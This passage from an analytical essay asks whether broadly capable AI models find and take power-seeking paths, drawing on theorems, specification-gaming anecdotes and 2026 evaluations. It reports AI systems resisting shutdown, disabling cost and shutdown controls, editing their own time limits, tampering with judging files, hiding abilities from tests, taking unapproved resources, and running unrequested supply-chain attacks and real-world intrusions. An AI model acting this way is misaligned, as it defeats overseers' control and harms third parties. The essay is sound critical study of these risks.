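Turner and Tadepalli also consider discovery, but only informally. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game. Because it never reached the other rooms, changing the rewards there could not affect its training or redirect it. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, can find more combinations of items and remember how to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect it to be more retargetable, and speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable in general.

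This is a plausible link between capability and convergent behaviour, but it concerns greater skill at a single task rather than a wider range of skills. An agent that has explored every room of the temple is much better at that game but no better at anything else. The comparison does separate incentive from ability, however. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were safe because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, even though their goals already gave them a reason to resist.

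### Goals that come from training

Counting every rearrangement of the rewards means treating any goal as possible, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) narrow the set to goals for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

Several goals can be consistent with the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end explained its success equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

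Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never saw in training. Training placed no limit on the rewards of these unseen states, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If shutdown is best under one such goal, its reward must be higher than that of any state that a patient agent could keep returning to. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of these states makes avoiding shutdown best. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the toy case.

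The proof assumes a patient agent that has learned a goal, with every goal that fits its training equally likely. It also assumes that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state. This last condition makes the effect of breadth hard to predict. Training across many domains leaves fewer states unseen, so it settles more of the agent's goal and the theorem applies in fewer cases. But broad competence may let the agent reach more states, which would increase *n*. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

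Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) instead modelled resources directly. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, their agent distributes its resources among the regions of its world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gains. Tarsney objects that all these theorems depend on fairly specific assumptions about goals or environments, so they offer limited support for a thesis about a wide range of both.

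### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney tries to use fewer assumptions. He represents a situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goal is random only in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and no goal is ruled out except indifference between all outcomes.

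In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. He proves that a random agent choosing between the two is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent will choose that position with probability 1. Survival fits the definition fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

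Information also fits this pattern if acquiring it uses no time or other resources, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Under that condition, learning about a new domain would therefore be a convergent path.

Tarsney compares situations one agent might be in, but the definition extends naturally to comparing different systems. A broad system that can do everything a specialised one can, and more, has more power in this sense. A shallow generalist and a deep specialist usually can't be ranked this way, since each can bring about results the other can't.

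A finer measure would not solve this problem, because Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. If nine outcomes are good and one is terrible, the first power is better, because the agent can rule out the terrible outcome, which would still have an 8 per cent chance under the second. If only one outcome is good, the second power is better, because it gives that outcome a 25 per cent chance rather than 11 per cent.

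An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal benefits from that power, so the gaps in the ranking matter less. In a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it requires sacrifices and carries risks, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an agent will do.

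One agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

### From usefulness to pursuit

Some philosophers doubt that these results show much about danger. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but informative, because they imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power. Turner and colleagues' detour example supports this reply, since seeking power could not be a mistake for most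 goals if it were useful by definition.

Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but does not count power among them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that disempowering humans would help them do so. It could even reduce their options by leaving them with fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

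Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Goal realisation can therefore be true while goal pursuit is false. The same can happen when an agent fails to discover what would help it achieve its goals.

He argues that the shutdown theorem does not support the catastrophic claim. At most, it gives a reason to think that an agent already pursuing a harmful goal would resist anyone who tried to stop it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

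Thorstad also questions whether rearranged goals are relevant to real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives values that are possible, but that he could not easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, discovering more harmful paths may not make a trained system much more likely to take one.

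Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers this objection, because it counts only goals that fit the training. But it treats all those goals as equally likely, whereas Thorstad expects a capable learner to carry its values over to new situations fairly reliably. He reports that GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving people tumours for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its behaviour when it has tools and a task.

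Ngo and colleagues argue that training could make the problem worse. A system with misaligned goals might behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would then reinforce the misaligned goals behind that behaviour. Carlsmith allows that training might prevent power-seeking, since developers can actively aim for that, which evolution never did with humans. Even so, he expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic goals to show some tendency to seek power by default.

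An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney accepts that such an agent would not be guaranteed to choose the more powerful position. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents could still tend towards power on average. This reply is less useful for systems whose developers have trained them to respect limits.

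All the theorems keep the agent's goal fixed, so they do not test Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to protect their goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to take the means to any of its goals. An obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal while deciding whether to allow the change, and can foresee that the change would make success less likely. If their argument succeeds, it still applies only to goal preservation. The chess robot would have a reason to stay plugged in during today's game even if it had no reason to resist a new interest in checkers tomorrow.

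## What have specialised systems discovered?

Specialised systems often find solutions that surprise the people who built them. Researchers used to share these stories by word of mouth, but two papers have now collected many of them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers 32 accounts from work on evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the ones that score best. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning. Most of the systems in these accounts optimised a single score in a single setting.

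### New strategies and task exploits

AlphaGo found a new strategy within the rules. It learned largely by playing Go against itself, with winning as its goal. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some of them thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. David Silver, one of its developers, said in an interview that self-play accumulates millions of small discoveries until the system reaches ideas that people have not had.

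Move 37 is an instrumental path, since the stone was only a means of winning. It is not a convergent one, because it is useful only in Go. It is also not a task exploit, because it did not depend on a flaw in the game or the reward.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, by contrast, the problem was the reward. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the in-game score, assuming that this would teach it to finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

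A system can also exploit a fault in the simulator, even when the score is sensible. In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The software scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. But the simulator could not store very large numbers, Lehman and colleagues recount, so it recorded a large enough force as zero. The algorithm almost immediately produced controllers that braked with enormous force, which received perfect scores but would have been disastrous in a real landing.

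Circling the lagoon and overflowing the simulator's arithmetic are both task exploits. Neither would help with a different goal, even in another boat race or a better simulator.

### Seizing and locking objects

The hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) produced something closer to a convergent path. Two teams of one to three agents played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each hider received a reward of 1 while all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders had a head start, during which the seekers could not move.

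Nothing in the reward mentioned objects, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area that kept agents near them. Even so, the agents went through six stages of strategy:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them before the seekers could move.
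5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders then locked every box they were not using.

Riding the box is a task exploit. The simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move both by holding on to the box. Some hiders also exploited the simulator by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it out through the wall.

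Locking the ramps did not depend on such an error. The hiders took control of resources before their rivals could use them, which resembles the resource acquisition on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. The strategy also comes close to passing the goal-swapping test, because the two teams had opposite goals and both needed control of the boxes and ramps. Locking the ramps would probably still have helped if the hiders' goal had been to guard a treasure or keep the seekers in one corner.

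To test whether the agents could use the skill for other goals, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first learned to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, two of which involved locking boxes. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. On the task most like hide-and-seek, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually matched the agents that started from scratch but took longer to do so.

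Baker and colleagues think the gains came from reusing representations of the scene rather than skills. The agents may have had skills that were too entangled with the rest of the network for retraining to bring out. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think the agents had learned a general lesson about controlling resources.

Variety in training did matter, however. When the researchers randomised the layout less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and some hiders merely ran away with boxes as shields. The variety was within one small domain, so this is only indirect evidence that competence in many domains would lead to more discoveries.

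### Accidental convergent paths

Several other narrow systems did things that sound like convergent paths. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that performed those tasks half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still copy faster later.

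GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, tampered with the standard it was judged by. In one experiment, candidate programs scored well if their output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others, although they were still broken.

Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to win small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents moved their units outside the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own computer player, which was stronger, took over. In another case, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, without the capacitors it normally needs. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and used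 them as its output.

Whether these count as convergent paths depends on how one describes them:

| System | Specific description | General description |
|---|---|---|
| Digital organisms | Stop copying when certain inputs appear | Hide an ability from an examiner |
| GenProg | Delete the files with the target output | Remove the standard of judgement |
| StarCraft II agents | Leave the area under the training software's control | Hand the work to a more capable agent |
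| Evolved circuit | Amplify signals from nearby computers | Use resources from outside the task |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Lock the ramps during the head start | Control resources that rivals need |

Every general description names a step that would help with many goals. Only one of the five specific descriptions does, and that step, locking the ramps, would help with many goals only in a world of boxes and walls. An organism that stops when given one set of inputs can't hide anything from an examiner who uses others, as Ofria found when he varied them. These systems found instances of convergent paths without gaining a general ability to take such paths, and none is known to have used its discovery for a second goal.

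The evolved circuit also weakens one premise of the argument for breadth, that a system usually needs a little knowledge of a domain to notice a path in it. Arbital's hypothetical program, which uses its own transistors as a radio, seems to need knowledge of electronics. Bird and Layzell's algorithm had none, but it built a receiver by trying circuits and keeping the ones that scored well.

But this kind of search works only if partial progress raises the score. Bird and Layzell rewarded any output, even noise, so a poor receiver scored better than a circuit that produced nothing. Suppose a path has five steps with 100 options at each. A search needs at most 500 trials if each correct step raises the score, but up to 10 billion (100⁵) if only the complete path does. Broad knowledge would therefore matter most for long paths whose early steps bring no reward, such as earning money to rent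 a server.

### A general model against a chess engine

A chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) comes closest to directly comparing general and specialised systems. It pitted general reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before acting, against a strong chess engine. Some of the models sometimes altered the recorded state of the game instead of trying to outplay the engine, while the engine only played chess.

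The specialised system had no access to the files and no means of using them. As *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) explains, an engine such as Stockfish takes a position and calculates the best move. Its rate of tampering had to be zero, whatever it might have done with the files, so the comparison does not show that knowing about computers as well as chess led the general models to a path that the engine missed.

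General models also had more to gain than the chess engine from a route that avoided chess, because the engine could expect to win by playing normally. The unrestricted version of Stockfish 8 has an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of about 3300, well above any human player. In a test in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level over 20 games with a version of Stockfish limited to 2200. Most of the other models did little better than random choice against a version limited to 1320, even though all the models only had to choose from a list of candidate moves. If the ratings are comparable, the 1,100-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the unrestricted engine gives Gemini an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(1100/400)), or about 0.2 per cent.

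GenProg, a narrow system, had no built-in knowledge of files or tests, but it could run programs that deleted files, and one of them deleted the file used to judge its results. A system with that kind of access therefore doesn't need breadth to tamper in this way. Breadth may still make it easier for a system to discover such tampering, because a language model can read about a file and work out what changing it would do, whereas GenProg found the deletion by chance over several generations.

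Altering a chess position is a task exploit, like the chess robot's trick of raising its own count of wins, although the skill needed to alter the position would be useful more widely. The study shows that general models can find and use such an exploit, but it doesn't show that they can do so because they are general.

### What foundation models add

Foundation models are large models trained on very broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Dharna and colleagues argue that these models' common sense doesn't stop them from exploiting rewards, and that they "supercharge" such failures by giving the search a better grasp of norms and expectations to exploit. Some of their cases support this claim better than others.

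One case compares a broader model with a narrower one. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model on a huge number of videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make a useless item appear without crafting it, and the reward function still counted the item. The agent exploited this and never learned to make even a pickaxe. The narrower version, trained only on the first few minutes of human play, avoided this exploit.

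The model with broader training exploited the shortcut more, but probably not because that training made more paths available. The researchers attribute the difference to the narrower model's stronger habits of gathering materials and making tools, which made it less likely to stray into the shortcut. They also suggest that an agent good enough to reach the later rewards would abandon the shortcut, since fake items can't be used to make anything else. If so, greater skill at a task can make exploiting it less attractive. Both models could only play Minecraft, so neither was general in the usual sense.

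In a second case, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of progress to reward an agent playing NetHack, a game set in a dungeon. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so monsters kept changing appearance. When one beside it looked like the Oracle, the game's software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers speculate that the language model's guidance led to deeper exploration. But the agent itself could only play NetHack, and it found only a task exploit.

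The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out machine learning research, came closer to a convergent path by extending its own time limit, since more running time is useful for almost any computational goal. Its designers limited each experiment to two hours. When one run hit the limit, the system edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched its own script, which then kept starting new copies until it crashed.

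GenProg faced a similar limit on how much processor time its programs could use. It produced programs that slept forever and so used none. This was a task exploit, because it satisfied the limit without gaining any computing time, whereas the AI Scientist tried to get more computing time. This difference is what we would expect if broad competence favours convergent paths, but it rests on two cases, and the AI Scientist could edit the script that set its own limit.

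Dharna and colleagues also note that in the GPT-4 CAPTCHA case, the researchers testing GPT-4 had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and carried out the model's actions on the web. The model chose to claim a visual impairment, but it did not come up with the idea of getting a human to help. The case is therefore better evidence of a willingness to deceive than of the discovery of an instrumental path.

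### What anecdotes can show about frequency

Ofria's organisms are enough to show that a system needs no general intelligence to behave differently under test, because a single anecdote can refute a claim that something never happens. A collection of anecdotes can also show that a behaviour occurs with more than one method. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk. When no foot was allowed to touch the ground, it found a gait in which the robot flips over and walks on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid, trained by reinforcement learning, slid along on its hips under a similar condition.

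Anecdotes are much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that seemed unsafe. Neither group could count the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Ninety stories could have come from 180 projects or from 9,000, so the rate could be one in two or one in a hundred. Dharna and colleagues may be right to call unexpected behaviour "commonplace", but their collection can't establish it.

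Comparing narrow and general systems is even harder. If general models accounted for more of the stories, that could be because more people use them, they have more tools, or researchers watch them more closely. Dharna and colleagues also mostly leave out staged tests of manipulation and coercion, which excludes many of the best-known cases involving general models. Their claim that foundation models intensify these failures is therefore a plausible hypothesis with a few examples but no measured difference in rates.

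Both collections also mainly record paths that systems took. A narrow optimiser has no reason to pass up a path that raises its score, so its discoveries tend to show in its behaviour. A general model might notice a path and decline to take it, and people are unlikely to submit such cases.

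## Do more capable general models find and take more instrumental paths?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that more capable general models find more instrumental paths, but their results conflict on whether such models take more of them. They all compare general models with one another, or one model at several stages of its training. The systems therefore differ in capability and training, and no experiment varies breadth while holding both constant.

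### Shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven tasks like those a company might give a remote assistant. Each task ran on an isolated computer with tools, logs and policy documents. Each task had an official route and a shortcut that was not mentioned in the prompt but that the model could find by looking around.

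| Task | Shortcut | What the shortcut gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall | Move credits from another team without approval | Money |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a more privileged account | Computing power |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable the cost and shutdown controls | More running time |
| Submit analyses before a machine closes down | Tamper with the shutdown controls | More running time |
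| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | Freedom from interruption |
| Resolve support tickets across several shifts | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | Memory |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve | A passed audit |

The first six gains would help with many other goals, so those shortcuts are close to convergent paths. The seventh is closer to a task exploit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give all seven the same label but acknowledge that some may not strictly fall under the instrumental convergence thesis.

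Every task came in eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer after each run, so the main results did not depend on the model's account of what it had done. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
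| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the first and last versions, and the others follow from the total and the published percentage differences. The policy permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases and was vague in another 14. In the remaining 54, a model broke a clear rule, and 37 of those runs came from the version with the official route blocked.

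Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts ninefold, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. A review of the transcripts confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits.

The two versions with a permitted shortcut differ only in whether the shortcut helps complete the task. The models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that they used it as a means to an end and not just because it was available. Because both versions allowed the shortcut, the comparison doesn't show whether the models would break rules. It also doesn't show that the paths are convergent. A test of that would keep the shortcut and change the goal, for example by checking whether a model that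 takes another team's credits to keep a service running would also take them to finish a translation.

### Differences between the ten models

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases, taking the shortcut in 17.3 per cent and 16.7 per cent of their runs respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5 per cent. Zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, which is still far below the Gemini models' rates.

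Capability does not explain this pattern. Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its Pro models but had almost the same rate, while leading models from three developers had rates at opposite ends of the range. Differences in training are an obvious explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

Small changes to the instructions also mattered. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the highest rates, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the honest route was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. The models' propensity to take the shortcut can therefore change a great deal while their capability stays the same.

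In one pair of transcripts, the official route to covering a budget shortfall was blocked, and safe savings still left the service 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 more likely held back than missed the shortcut, since it had access to the transfer tool, but the scoring did not record whether a model had noticed the shortcut. The benchmark therefore measures whether models choose a shortcut much better than whether they discover one, and the argument for breadth is mainly about discovery.

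The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Reviewers found clear signs of this in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Instrumental answers at different stages of training

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 prompts that each describe a situation and ask a model how it would act. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. A second model then judges whether the answer shows the behaviour. Since the tested model only writes an answer, the benchmark measures what the model proposes rather than what it would do with real tools.

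Some prompts also invite the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, including steps that people may not immediately notice. A model that suggests something underhand may only be answering the question.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion parameters, saved during its later training. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers and then to prefer better answers over worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic verifier.

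| Stage | Instrumental answers, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that later training narrowed the model's behaviour to what the verifier rewards, and gathering resources or resisting shutdown does little to help a model produce a correct proof. If so, a model can get better at reasoning while proposing fewer instrumental paths.

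The evidence for this curve is weak. One answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and the versions on either side of the peak scored only 34 and 38 per cent. The p-values for the overall fall from 19 answers to 9 are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body, for what appear to be the same two tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

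The judging is a bigger problem. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a check, agreed with it on 68.75 per cent of answers on average and on only 55 per cent at the peak. The published agreement rates were 75.0 per cent after imitation and 88.2 per cent for the final model, which match the shares of answers that GPT-4o did not flag. The average difference between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score at both stages. Both patterns would appear if Gemini had scored every answer zero. Gemini may therefore have flagged almost nothing as instrumental at any stage, in which case the rise and fall depend on GPT-4o's scores alone.

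The cap on response length could also have affected the result. Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024, presumably counted in tokens (word fragments). OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons before it answers, so if training made its reasoning longer, the judge may have received less of the final models' answers.

The study also included a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters. Its rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end of training, and was higher than the smaller model's at both stages. Comparing the two models is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of capability with the training recipe held fixed. But the final models differed on only 18 prompts. The larger model gave the instrumental answer on 13 of these and the smaller model on the other five, a split that chance could produce.

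### Gaming in large programming tasks

Stronger models do better on a benchmark of specification gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. The benchmark measures gaming as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

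Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests and so had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, so the ranking is closer to a measure of breadth than most capability scores are. However, models that do well on MMLU also tend to be better at programming, which is all that SpecBench tests.

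Most of the gap probably comes from agents building features that worked separately but failed together. This was far more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. In one database task, an agent made a mistake that an honest programmer of limited skill might also make. The part of its program that grouped records could not use columns that another part had joined, so the program passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests despite passing all the visible ones.

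One agent did cheat plainly when asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run, rather than the agent, discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

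A stored table of answers is a task exploit because it is useless for any other purpose. SpecBench therefore provides little evidence about convergent paths. It shows that stronger models need such exploits less, because a model that can build a working database gains less from one that only looks finished, or that they produce fewer half-working programs.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The trend reversed when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked at attacks outside the scope of an assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI ran three OpenAI models through a simulated security test with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other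 people trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

These attacks come closer to convergent paths than anything in SpecBench, because control of widely used software would help with a great many goals. They also cross domains, since Astra wrote code, created fake identities and deceived the developers who reviewed contributions. A system with only one of those skills could not complete this kind of path. But all three models can write code and persuasive messages, so breadth doesn't obviously distinguish them. Astra may have been better at security, better at long plans or more willing to attack.

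The set-up probably encouraged unusual routes. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. This resembles the blocked-route version of the office tasks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put only listed, local parts of the environment in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra was also the only one of the three to ask for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security describes awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, because a model that suspects its targets are fake may behave differently with real ones.

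OpenAI reports the opposite ranking for the two newest models, with Sol more likely than Astra to break security and safety rules across its alignment evaluations as a whole. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security company's blog, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorised target, which are 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra.

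Both results could be correct, because a model's propensity depends on the situation. Training may have taught Astra to respect a clearly marked target without teaching it to leave everything else alone. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. AISI built its simulations with information from earlier incidents, so it was looking where failures were most likely. Its figures therefore don't estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use.

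### Routes that nobody planted

A later AISI test measured discovery more directly. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, had none of the deliberate weaknesses that security exercises usually include for attackers to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and had to work out a route themselves.

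Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours against 42.6.

This is the strongest evidence that more capable general models find and complete more instrumental paths. No designer had planned the routes, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A set-up error weakens the result somewhat, because it gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack.

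Zero Energy provides no evidence about models' propensity to take instrumental paths, because AISI had assigned the attack. It also doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The successful runs drew on network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, which are separate specialities but all belong to computing, so a system trained only in computer security might combine them just as well.

### Incidents outside the simulations

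Models have also attacked real systems without being told to. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. As Help Net Security reports, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during its own tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet.

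Access to another organisation's computers is useful for many goals, so breaking in is close to a convergent path. If the OpenAI agents broke in to improve their evaluation results, they used that path to game a specification, much like a program that takes its owner's password to reset a counter.

These incidents show that such behaviour can happen outside a simulation, but not how often. Estimating a rate would also require counting the comparable evaluations in which the agents stayed inside the test environment.

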